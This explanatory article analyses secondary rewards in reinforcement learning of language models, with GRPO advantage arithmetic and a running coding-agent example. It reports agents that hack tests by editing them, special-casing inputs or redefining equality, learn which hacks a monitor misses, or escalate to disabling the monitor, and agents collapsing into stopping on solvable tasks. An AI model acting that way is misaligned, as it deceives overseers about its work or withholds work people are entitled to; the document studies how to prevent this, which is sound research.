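# Secondary rewards after a lost reward or a penalty in AI reinforcement learning

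## What a secondary reward is and when a model can earn one

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making the better-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. A task usually carries one main reward, called the primary reward, which an attempt either earns or doesn't. Some training schemes add a smaller, secondary reward that an attempt can still earn after losing the primary one, for instance by stopping safely, keeping to a rule or admitting a failure. It is not obvious how this affects the incentive to do the task. The system might keep trying and fail in a better way when it does fail, or it might give up on the task or find a way to collect the secondary reward without deserving it.

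Suppose a developer gives a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) a bug to fix and automated tests that the repaired program must pass. The agent may be unable to fix the bug because it is too hard or because the tests are wrong. It can try anyway, hack the tests (for example, by deleting the one that fails), or stop and say that it is stuck.

Agents face this choice, and they often choose badly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from two established coding benchmarks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, one altered test requires a function that checks for primes to return false for 7. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so an agent that passes has cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one set, although its prompt included an instruction to stop and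 explain if it found the tests faulty. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected output, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

The researchers then added a formal exit, a string that the agent could submit to call for a human and end the run. GPT-5's cheating fell to 9%, and cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. *EPISTEME* (2026), a later study that reuses these tasks, likewise treats reporting the faulty test as the right response. But in the 2025 experiment, the exit was only an instruction in the prompt, and the researchers did not reward any model for stopping. The result is evidence that some models will take an exit when they have one, but it doesn't show what happens when training rewards them for taking it.

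### From a score to a change in the model

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop in which the developer samples responses from the model, gives each one a numerical score, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. For the coding agent, a response is a whole attempt, with all its commands and edits, and a program typically scores it 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The standard name for this kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert (2025) uses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

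The word "reward" is a little misleading here, because the number is assigned after the attempt is over and changes only what the model does in later attempts. Saying that an agent "still has something to earn" after losing the primary reward means that some unsuccessful attempts score higher than others, and that training shifts the model toward the higher-scoring kind.

Training can therefore reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing one exact movie quotation, with no reward for a near miss. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a 40-step plateau, but another that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Likewise, if the coding agent never stops to say that it is stuck, it never earns the reward for doing so.

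The raw score does not drive the update by itself. Much current work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and converts each attempt's reward into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

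Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far apart they lie. A positive advantage makes an attempt like that one more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so that a group with identical rewards doesn't cause a division by zero. Some versions leave out the division altogether.)

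Each row applies the formula to a group of four attempts at the bug. An attempt earns 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them. In the last two rows, an attempt can also earn 0.4 for stopping and saying so.

| The four attempts | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passes, three fail | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
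| One stops, three fail | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two pass, one stops, one fails | 1, 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | +0.94, +0.94, −0.47, −1.41 |

When all four attempts fail and there is no other reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) give a similar bug-fix example and note that all-fail groups dominate early training on long tasks. A secondary reward can restore a signal, but only if some attempts earn it and others don't. If all four received the same 0.4, every advantage would still be zero.

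In the third row, one attempt stops for a reward of 0.4 while the other three fail. It gets the same push as a lone attempt that fixes the bug for a reward of 1. GRPO compares each only with the three failures in its group, and dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the difference in size. In the last row, where the group includes two successes, the same 0.4 makes stopping less likely. The effect of a secondary reward therefore depends on the other attempts in the group as well as on its nominal size. This is one cause of the collapse to the fallback, where a model ends up always stopping and never attempting the task.

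### Two ways to lose the primary reward

The coding agent can lose its primary reward because its honest attempt to fix the bug fails the tests, or because someone catches it cheating. A secondary reward competes with something different in each case.

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored instead of doing the task. It is common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of attempts across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks, though its fairly broad definition includes copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests. One countermeasure is a monitor, an automatic check that reads the record of each attempt and flags suspected hacks. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues,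 2026) mentions monitors such as keyword detectors and language models used as judges. When the monitor flags an attempt, the training program applies a penalty, which may be a deduction or the loss of the whole reward.

Monitors can make systematic mistakes. In the setup of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the monitor never flags hacks with a certain feature, and a model can learn which hacks those are. An undetected hack keeps the full primary reward, so the training algorithm reinforces it as if it were a success. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes this arrangement, with a reward for accomplishing the mission and a deduction only when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Any secondary reward therefore also has to compete with the full reward for an undetected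 hack.

When a model is likely to fail a task honestly, it can stop and take the secondary reward or make a long-shot attempt at the main one. If stopping and a wrong guess both score 0, the model has no reason to stop, since the guess might work. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses to a factual question, "I don't know" and a fabrication. If both score −1, their advantages are equal and training favors neither. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, training favors it over the fabrication. The risk is that the model will also say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, or that a coding agent will give up on bugs it could have fixed.

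When the concern is misconduct, a secondary reward competes with the hack by giving an agent that can't fix the bug something to gain from leaving the tests alone. But it can also weaken the penalty for hacking. If an attempt that the monitor has flagged can still earn the secondary reward, for example by admitting the hack, the agent loses less when it is caught. The designer therefore has to decide whether the secondary reward remains available after a penalty, a choice that doesn't arise for honest failure.

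If the penalty only removes the primary reward, a detected hack and an honest failure both score 0. GRPO then gives them the same advantage within a group, so training doesn't reinforce the honest failure over the hack. A deduction below zero for the hack would separate the two, as would a small reward that only the honest failure can earn.

### Four forms of secondary reward

A model can earn a fallback reward by stopping. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each attempt 1 for success, $c$ for the fallback and 0 for an error, with $c$ between 0 and 1. A coding agent might undo its edits, say that it is stuck and receive 0.4. Depending on the setting, the fallback could also be answering "I don't know" to a mathematics problem, restoring a database to an earlier state or handing the task to another model. In a maze that Arora and colleagues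 built for their experiments, the fallback is reaching a designated safe square. An open passage leads to that square, while reaching the goal requires solving the maze.

Other papers use different numbers, and a secondary reward can even be zero, provided that errors score less. Wei and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1, 0 and −λ, where λ is the penalty for an error in the domain (the suggested values are 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes +1 and −1 and makes the reward for abstaining adjustable. All of these can be rescaled so that success earns 1 and error earns 0. The reward for abstaining then becomes $c = 0.5$ in Wei and colleagues' scheme and $c = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ in the scheme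 with λ, which is 0.5 for homework and about 0.99 for medicine. Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the model's confidence is below $c$. Rescaling is harmless under GRPO, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged (apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator).

Partial credit rewards a model for completing part of a task. The coding agent might earn 0.2 for writing a test that reproduces the bug, even if it never fixes the bug. Clay and colleagues used partial credit on a competition mathematics problem, where a language model judge gave points for any of five valid components of the solution. Because the credit is for progress, it encourages the model to work toward the primary reward rather than bypass it, at least when the scorer can tell real progress from the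 appearance of it. Li and Shi doubt that scorers usually can, because they think that bad moves are easy to detect in the environments where agents work, but real progress is hard to certify.

They prefer signals tied to rules because of that asymmetry. In their scheme, the agent receives a deduction for breaking a rule and a small credit for carrying out a required step. The coding agent might gain a little for running the tests before it submits and lose a little for editing the test files, whether or not it fixes the bug. An agent that phones a bank on a customer's behalf might earn the credit for completing the authentication steps. The rules are "outcome-neutral", meaning that following or breaking them doesn't determine whether the task succeeds, so the agent can't learn them from a reward for the outcome alone.

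The remaining form is a reward for an honest report. The coding agent submits its program, then states that it wrote a special case to get past one test, and earns credit because the statement is true. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) includes experiments that rewarded models directly for disclosing that they had failed at Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In some schemes the report is a separate document, called a confession, that is rewarded only for honesty.

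The forms of secondary reward differ in whether an agent can earn them in the same attempt as the primary reward. An agent can complete the task and also earn credit for keeping a rule or reporting honestly, but it must give up the task to take a fallback reward. Based on this difference alone, the fallback reward is probably the one an agent is most likely to pursue instead of the task. Rewards that add to a success seem less likely to displace it, but an agent might earn them with superficial effort, for example by running tests and ignoring the results.

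"Consolation reward" is an informal phrase, and searching for it won't turn up much of this literature, which uses narrower terms. Wei and colleagues and *KARL* (2026) use "ternary reward" for the whole three-valued scheme. "Abstention reward" is the middle value when the fallback is declining to answer, and Arora and colleagues' "fallback reward" also covers other kinds of stopping. Li and Shi call the bonus for complying with a rule "fulfillment credit".

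We need evidence on three questions about the coding agent. Does it still fix the bugs it would have fixed without the secondary reward? Does it cheat less, counting the hacks that the monitor misses? Does it exploit the secondary reward, by declaring itself stuck on bugs it could fix or by confessing to whatever earns the reward?

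## What the arithmetic of incentives predicts

The simplest way to predict the effect of a secondary reward is to assume that training finds the behavior with the highest expected reward, meaning the reward averaged over all the ways an attempt could turn out. Real training often falls short of this, but the assumption gives a baseline for the coding agent that takes only a few lines of algebra to work out. Here, saying that the agent "prefers" an option means that the option has the higher expected reward.

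### When trying beats stopping

Suppose that fixing the bug earns 1, stopping and saying so earns $c$, and a wrong fix earns 0. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The expected reward for trying is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Stopping earns $c$ for certain, so trying is better only if $p > c$. With $c = 0.4$, the agent should attempt a bug it would fix half the time and stop on one it would fix a quarter of the time. With $c = 0$, it should attempt any bug it has some chance of fixing.

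So the secondary reward leaves the incentive to do the task intact for bugs above the break-even point and removes it for bugs below. The cost depends on the mix of bugs. Imagine 100 of them: 50 that the agent would fix 90% of the time, 30 that it would fix 30% of the time, and 20 that it would fix 5% of the time. If it knows which are which, it should get these results on average:

| Fallback reward | Bugs attempted | Fixed | Wrong fixes | Stopped |
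|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

With a fallback reward of $c = 0.2$, the agent produces one fewer correct fix and 19 fewer wrong ones. Raising $c$ to 0.4 removes another nine correct fixes and another 21 wrong ones. Even a perfectly trained agent therefore solves fewer tasks than it could, because it earns more expected reward by giving up on some tasks it might have solved. At the break-even point, an agent gives up one correct fix for every $(1-c)/c$ errors it avoids, which is four errors at $c = 0.2$, 1.5 at 0.4, and 0.25 at 0.8. A developer who thinks a wrong fix does no more harm than an honest "I'm stuck" has no reason to set $c$ above zero.

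All of this assumes that the agent can tell easy bugs from hard ones. If it can't, it sees a 55% chance of fixing each bug, so it should attempt all of them when $c$ is below 0.55 and none when $c$ is above. Moving $c$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would then cut the number of fixes from 55 to zero. The agent would collapse to the fallback because it doesn't know its own chances on each bug, even if the training algorithm has no flaw. The rule fits one observation from the maze experiments of Arora and colleagues, that standard training could produce a useful policy when the reward for reaching the safe square was lower than the policy's success rate.

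But the success rate changes during training, and the rule uses only the current rate. An agent might fix certain bugs 10% of the time at first, but would fix them 80% of the time after practice. With $c = 0.4$, stopping is the better choice at the start, and an agent that always stops gets no practice.

### Paying for the fallback or charging for errors

A developer could instead leave the reward for stopping at 0 and deduct something for a wrong fix. That sounds harsher than paying the agent to stop, but the two schemes can create exactly the same incentive. Start with rewards of 1, $c$ and 0 for success, fallback and error. Subtracting $c$ from each gives $1-c$, 0 and $-c$. Dividing by $1-c$ then gives

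$$1, \quad 0, \quad -\frac{c}{1-c}$$

To see that this doesn't change which behavior is best, let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the shares of attempts that end in success, fallback and error. They add up to 1, so

$$p_S - \frac{c}{1-c}\,p_E = \frac{(p_S + c\,p_F) - c}{1-c}$$

The left side is the average reward under the penalty scheme, and the right side is the average reward under the fallback scheme after the same subtraction and division. The same behavior therefore maximizes both. For example, a reward of 0.4 for stopping creates the same incentives as a penalty of about 0.67 for an error.

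Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in a proposal for testing language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models keep making things up confidently partly because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass unit tests, much as the developer grades the coding agent.

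Their proposal is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that is exactly $t$ confident then expects

$$t \times 1 - (1-t) \times \frac{t}{1-t} = 0$$

from answering, the same as from abstaining, so answering pays only above the threshold. This is the break-even rule with $t$ in place of $c$. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Some national exams for people have worked this way too, including earlier versions of the American SAT, and Kalai and colleagues treat a penalty for wrong answers and partial credit for blanks as equivalent.

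They also argue for stating the threshold in the instructions, so that one model can do well at every level of caution. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to settle on some trade-off between accuracy and errors, and no single model is best for all penalties unless it is always right. Their proposal concerns evaluation, but the same reasoning applies to training. A coding agent that can't see $c$ has to learn one fixed level of caution, even if some of its users would prefer an attempt that will probably fail to no attempt.

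The equivalence between rewards and penalties holds because every attempt receives the shift once, at the end. In tasks where reward accumulates over many steps, a constant added to every step adds up to more in long attempts than in short ones. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a shift can change the best policy in tasks that end. Suppose the developer deducts 0.05 for every command the coding agent runs. A fix that is certain to work but takes 20 commands now earns $1 - 1 = 0$, while stopping after two commands earns $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. The agent therefore earns more by giving up on a bug it is sure it can fix. A bonus of 0.05 per command would instead reward the agent for running unnecessary commands.

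The shift also has to apply to every possible outcome, including the one that cheating adds. If the developer raises the reward for stopping from 0 to 0.4 but leaves the score for a detected hack unchanged, the hack becomes less attractive relative to stopping.

### When the agent can also hack the tests

Suppose that the monitor catches a hack with probability $d$. A hack that it misses earns the full reward of 1, and a hack that it catches earns $x$, which may be negative. The expected reward for hacking is then

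$$(1-d) + d\,x$$

If the agent has no real chance of fixing the bug, its alternative is to stop and earn $c$. It prefers to stop when

$$x < \frac{c - (1-d)}{d}$$

If a monitor catches half of all hacks, $d = 0.5$. Without a secondary reward, $c$ is 0 and $x$ has to be below −1, so the developer must deduct more than an honest success is worth. With $c = 0.4$, $x$ only has to be below −0.2, so the secondary reward reduces the required penalty by four-fifths.

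Better detection also reduces the necessary penalty. If the monitor catches 80% of hacks, the threshold is −0.25 without a secondary reward and +0.25 with one. A positive threshold means that the developer needs no deduction and can just withhold the reward when the monitor flags a hack. The threshold is positive whenever $c + d$ is greater than 1. With a weak monitor that catches only 20% of hacks, the thresholds are −4 and −2, so the secondary reward halves the necessary penalty, but the penalty is still very large.

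The probability of detection varies between hacks. For hacks that the monitor never flags, like those in the setup of Ward, Hu and colleagues, $d$ is zero and the expected reward is 1 whatever the value of $x$, so any fallback reward below 1 is worth less than the hack. An agent that can tell which hacks the monitor misses should keep using them, and increasing the penalty for the others only makes the undetected ones more attractive by comparison.

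The secondary reward also matters only on bugs that the agent would probably fail to fix. If the agent has a 70% chance of fixing a bug honestly, trying has an expected reward of 0.7, which is better than stopping for 0.4, so hacking has to beat 0.7 with or without the secondary reward.

So far a caught hacker has had no access to the secondary reward. Suppose now that it does, perhaps because the agent can undo its edits after the monitor flags it, say that it is stuck, and collect the usual 0.4. If the penalty only removes the primary reward, the expected reward for hacking becomes $(1-d) + d\,c$. Subtracting what the agent would get by stopping at once gives

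$$(1-d) + d\,c - c = (1-d)(1-c)$$

This is positive whenever $d$ is less than 1, so hacking first and stopping only when caught has a higher expected reward than stopping honestly, even if the monitor catches 99% of hacks. The agent gets a chance at the full reward and still receives the consolation reward if it is caught.

The next table compares the arrangements for a bug that the agent can't fix, with $d = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$. The last column shows how much the developer must deduct from a caught hacker, on top of the lost primary reward, to make stopping honestly the better choice.

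| Who can collect the 0.4 | Reward for stopping honestly | Expected reward for hacking, with no deduction | Deduction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only an agent that stops without hacking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| An agent that stops, and a caught hacker too | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Letting a caught hacker collect the secondary reward raises the necessary deduction from 0.2 to 0.6. That is still less than the 1.0 required with no secondary reward, because the reward also makes honest stopping more valuable. But letting caught hackers collect it also does damage on bugs that the agent could have fixed. If an honest attempt has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, the agent prefers it when hacking earns 0.5 on average, but not when the secondary reward raises that average to 0.7. The scheme also treats detected cheating better than honest error, since a caught hacker gets 0.4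 and an honest agent that makes a mistake gets nothing.

A reward that every attempt can collect would avoid this problem, but it would not discourage hacking. If an agent receives the same extra 0.4 whether it hacks, fails honestly, stops or succeeds, the developer has only added a constant.

### An agent with nothing left to lose

The hacking inequality models an attempt as a single choice between cheating and stopping, but a coding agent may run dozens of commands, and the monitor might flag one early on. The agent's incentives after that depend on what it can still gain or lose.

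Economists have studied the same problem in criminal law. Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, starts from the expected punishment, which is, to a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine amounts to $100. A state can raise the expected punishment cheaply by making punishments more severe, but offenders also choose between offenses. If the law imposes death for both minor assault and murder, someone who has committed the assault faces no additional punishment for murder. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Extreme penalties for small offenses remove what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the difference in punishment between a smaller offense and a larger one.

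Suppose the coding agent edits one test at its tenth command and has 40 commands left. The monitor flags the edit, and the rules set the score for the attempt to 0 no matter what follows. The attempt will score 0 whether the agent restores the test and goes back to working on the bug or deletes the whole test suite, so training would not favor the first over the second. If a larger offense, such as disabling the monitor, could recover the lost reward, the agent could raise its score by trying it and would not lower its score by failing.

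A secondary reward for behaving well after the flag gives the agent something to lose. If the agent can still earn 0.4 by leaving the tests alone from then on, and the monitor would catch a further offense half the time, committing one lowers its expected secondary reward by 0.2. The secondary reward therefore deters offenses that would gain the agent less than 0.2. It would not deter an agent with a good chance of regaining the full reward.

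Like the reward in the table's last row, this one also weakens the deterrent against the first offense. An agent deciding whether to edit the first test can count on the 0.4 if the monitor catches it. The developer can avoid this by lowering all the totals for flagged attempts. For example, an agent that behaves well after a flag might end with −0.3, and one that offends again might end with −0.7. The difference of 0.4 still deters the second offense. The first hack now has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$, which is less than the 0.4 for stopping honestly. A secondary reward after a penalty only has to make the better continuation score higher than the worse one. The agent's total can still be negative, or lower than an honest failure would earn.

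It may also be better not to penalize the smallest offenses at all. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) analyze people who can choose among levels of a harmful activity. They conclude that the law should permit some range of very minor acts and that, for less harmful acts in general, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm. For the coding agent, this would mean reserving large deductions for conduct like deleting tests and deducting little or nothing for an unnecessary look at the test file. The analogy is limited, though, because the agent learns about penalties from scored attempts rather than from a published law. It will therefore learn the difference between −0.3 and −0.7 only if some flagged attempts in training receive each value.

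False alarms complicate matters further. Stigler argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between committing an offense and not committing one. With the coding agent, false alarms also make honest attempts less attractive relative to stopping. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and never flags an agent that stops. Trying then has an expected reward of $0.9p + 0.1x$, and it beats a fallback reward of 0.4 only if

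$$p > \frac{0.4 - 0.1x}{0.9}$$

If $x$ is −1, the agent needs a 56% chance of success before trying is worthwhile, instead of 40%. If $x$ is −5, it must be certain of success. A developer who compensates for poor detection with a huge penalty may therefore produce an agent that stops on every bug, including those it could easily fix. Whether training responds to penalty size in this way needs to be tested experimentally.

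### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added extra rewards for a different purpose, to speed up learning. When the main reward is rare, a bonus for moving in the right direction can guide the learner toward it. This practice is called reward shaping, and it raises the question of which bonuses researchers can add without changing the best policy (the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward in the long run).

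Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ that the agent can be in. Higher numbers usually go to states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains from moving to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. With bonuses of this form, every policy that is best in the modified task is also best in the original one, and the reverse holds too.

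In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the idea with a bicycle that has to travel along a row of positions to a goal. Each move has a reward of -1. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal and nothing for moves away from it, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. The bicycle gains 1 from each such pair and can keep repeating it without reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by giving each position a potential 3 higher than the one before it. A step back then gives -4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported the same problem in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

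The reason potentials work is that the bonuses cancel over a whole attempt. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds them up for an attempt that starts in state $s_0$ and ends after $N$ steps in state $s_N$. If the original total is $U$, the total with bonuses is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials in between have cancelled out. The starting potential doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so it can't affect the choice of policy, but the final one can, because those actions determine where the attempt ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and the other with a reward of 0. If the first has a potential of 10 and the second has a potential of 1,000, the agent prefers the second for any discount factor above about 0.1. To guarantee that the best policy stays the same, the designer has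 to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends.

A fallback reward breaks this condition because it gives an extra $c$ for ending the attempt in one particular way, which amounts to leaving a potential of $c$ on that ending and zero on the others. This can change the best policy, and the designer wants it to change from "always try" to "try when $p > c$". If $c$ were so low that trying was still the better choice on every bug, the best policy would stay the same, but the agent would never use the fallback, so a useful fallback reward can't also be guaranteed harmless. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse to their theorem, which is that a bonus that doesn't come from a potential may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

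Partial credit can be potential-based only if the agent doesn't keep it. Suppose the coding agent gains 0.2 for writing a test that reproduces the bug. In the potential-based version, it loses the 0.2 if it deletes the test or when the attempt ends, whether or not it has fixed the bug, so the total is zero. If training gives each attempt a single score, this bonus has no effect because it cancels out within that score. If the agent keeps the 0.2, the bonus does have an effect, but it can also distort the agent's choices. For example, writing the test might use up time and lower the chance of a fix from 50% to 35%. The expected reward is then $0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55$ with the test and 0.5 without it, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by writing the test, even though it fixes fewer bugs.

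OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a bonus displacing the task. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

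*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based and so changed the best policy. But the agent had no separate reward for finishing the race. The researchers who trained the agent had assumed that the game's score would reflect success in the race. The case therefore doesn't show a secondary reward outweighing a primary one.

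The boat example is still relevant because the boat could collect the points repeatedly. A fallback reward doesn't have this problem. The attempt ends when the agent takes it, so the agent can earn at most $c$ that way. But credit for following a rule or completing a step can add up. If the coding agent earned 0.02 each time it ran the tests, 50 runs would earn it as much as fixing the bug, even if it never changed the program. Giving the credit only once per attempt would remove that incentive.

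## Why training algorithms can mishandle a small reward

The calculations so far assume that training finds the behavior with the highest expected reward. A real algorithm uses a few attempts at a time and changes the model in small steps. It can produce a coding agent that never tries to fix a bug, even if the rewards rank success above stopping and stopping above error. The algorithm may compute misleading advantages from sensible rewards, and its updates may shrink to almost nothing before it has corrected the mistake.

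### When every attempt scores the same

As the earlier examples with groups of four showed, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Li and Shi point out that the same is true when every attempt succeeds, and that some training methods discard both kinds of group.

To see when a second signal can fill the gap, write the total reward as $O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome (1 or 0), $\Phi$ is the second signal and $\beta$ is its weight. The variance of the rewards within a group (the square of their standard deviation) is then

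$$\operatorname{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

The covariance in the last term is positive if successful attempts tend to earn more of the second signal than failed ones, and negative if they tend to earn less. In an all-fail group, $O$ is constant, so the first and last terms are zero. That leaves $\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)$, which is positive only if some attempts earn more of the second signal than others.

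Li and Shi found that failed attempts earned different amounts of partial credit in one domain but not in another. In theorem proving, failed attempts often differed in how many goals they had left to prove. Giving credit for each completed goal eliminated the dead updates, which otherwise made up about 16 of every 40 training iterations. In software repair, they gave partial credit for the fraction of hidden tests passed, but this had no effect because no attempt passed any. A penalty for a forbidden command is more dependable, because early in training some attempts usually break the rule and others don't. Developers can check a signal in advance by measuring its variance across a few attempts by the untrained model.

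Variance in the rewards guarantees an update, but not necessarily a good one. If all the attempts in a group fail and one of them stopped early, the whole update favors stopping. Li and Shi call an extreme case of this the inaction trap. When they trained with a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. When every attempt in a group fails, a scheme with both an outcome reward and a secondary reward temporarily works like one with only the secondary reward.

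### How normalization erases the size of the reward

Take a group of eight attempts in which one stops for a reward of $c$ and seven make errors for 0. The mean is $c/8$ and the standard deviation is $c\sqrt{7}/8$, so the advantage of stopping is

$$\frac{c - c/8}{c\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The $c$ cancels, as the 0.4 did in the earlier group of four, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same effect. The size matters only when the group also contains a success:

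| Group of eight | $c$ | Success | Stop | Each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stop, seven errors | 0.1 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One stop, seven errors | 0.9 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One success, one stop, six errors | 0.1 | +2.63 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| One success, one stop, six errors | 0.4 | +2.44 | +0.67 | −0.52 |

In the mixed group, stopping gets a positive advantage once $c$ exceeds 1/7, the success rate of the seven attempts that didn't stop. So GRPO applies the break-even rule from the previous section, but it uses the success rate in one small group instead of the true success rate.

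These sampling errors don't average out. Suppose the agent fixes a certain bug in 10% of its tries and $c$ is 0.05, so that trying earns twice as much as stopping on average. In a group with one stop and seven tries, all seven tries fail 48% of the time, and stopping then gets an advantage of +2.65. In the other groups its advantage is negative, but usually only between −0.25 and −0.5. Averaged over all such groups, stopping has an advantage of about +1.1, so training moves the agent toward stopping even though trying earns more. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average would be about −0.04, which has the right sign.

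The distortion changes once stopping becomes the norm. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze groups in which at most one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions. In a group of eight, the lone answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the designer chose to deduct for errors. If $q$ is the chance that it is right, the average is

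$$\sqrt{7}\,q - \sqrt{7}\,(1-q) = \sqrt{7}\,(2q - 1)$$

These updates encourage an answer only when its chance of being correct, $q$, is above one half, whatever threshold the designer intended. If an error loses 4.5 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but the updates encourage answers above 50%. If stopping earns a fallback reward of 0.2, the updates discourage an attempt with a 30% chance of success, even though attempting earns more on average.

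Leaving out the division restores the size of the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when scores were noisy. But it doesn't always work. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right output format. Without the division, the model never learned the format, while a model trained with ordinary GRPO used it 76% of the time.

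The division can't be the only cause of collapse either. Arora and colleagues also trained their maze agent with RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the spread. With a fallback reward of 0.4, the agent collapsed to the safe square, as it did with GRPO.

### The abstention trap

*KARL* traces a similar collapse in question answering to the mix of groups early in training. The researchers sampled eight responses to each question from two open models and sorted these groups by the kinds of response they contained. They excluded groups with only one kind of response and groups with no abstentions, because the model learns nothing directly about abstaining from either. Most of the remaining groups contained only errors and abstentions.

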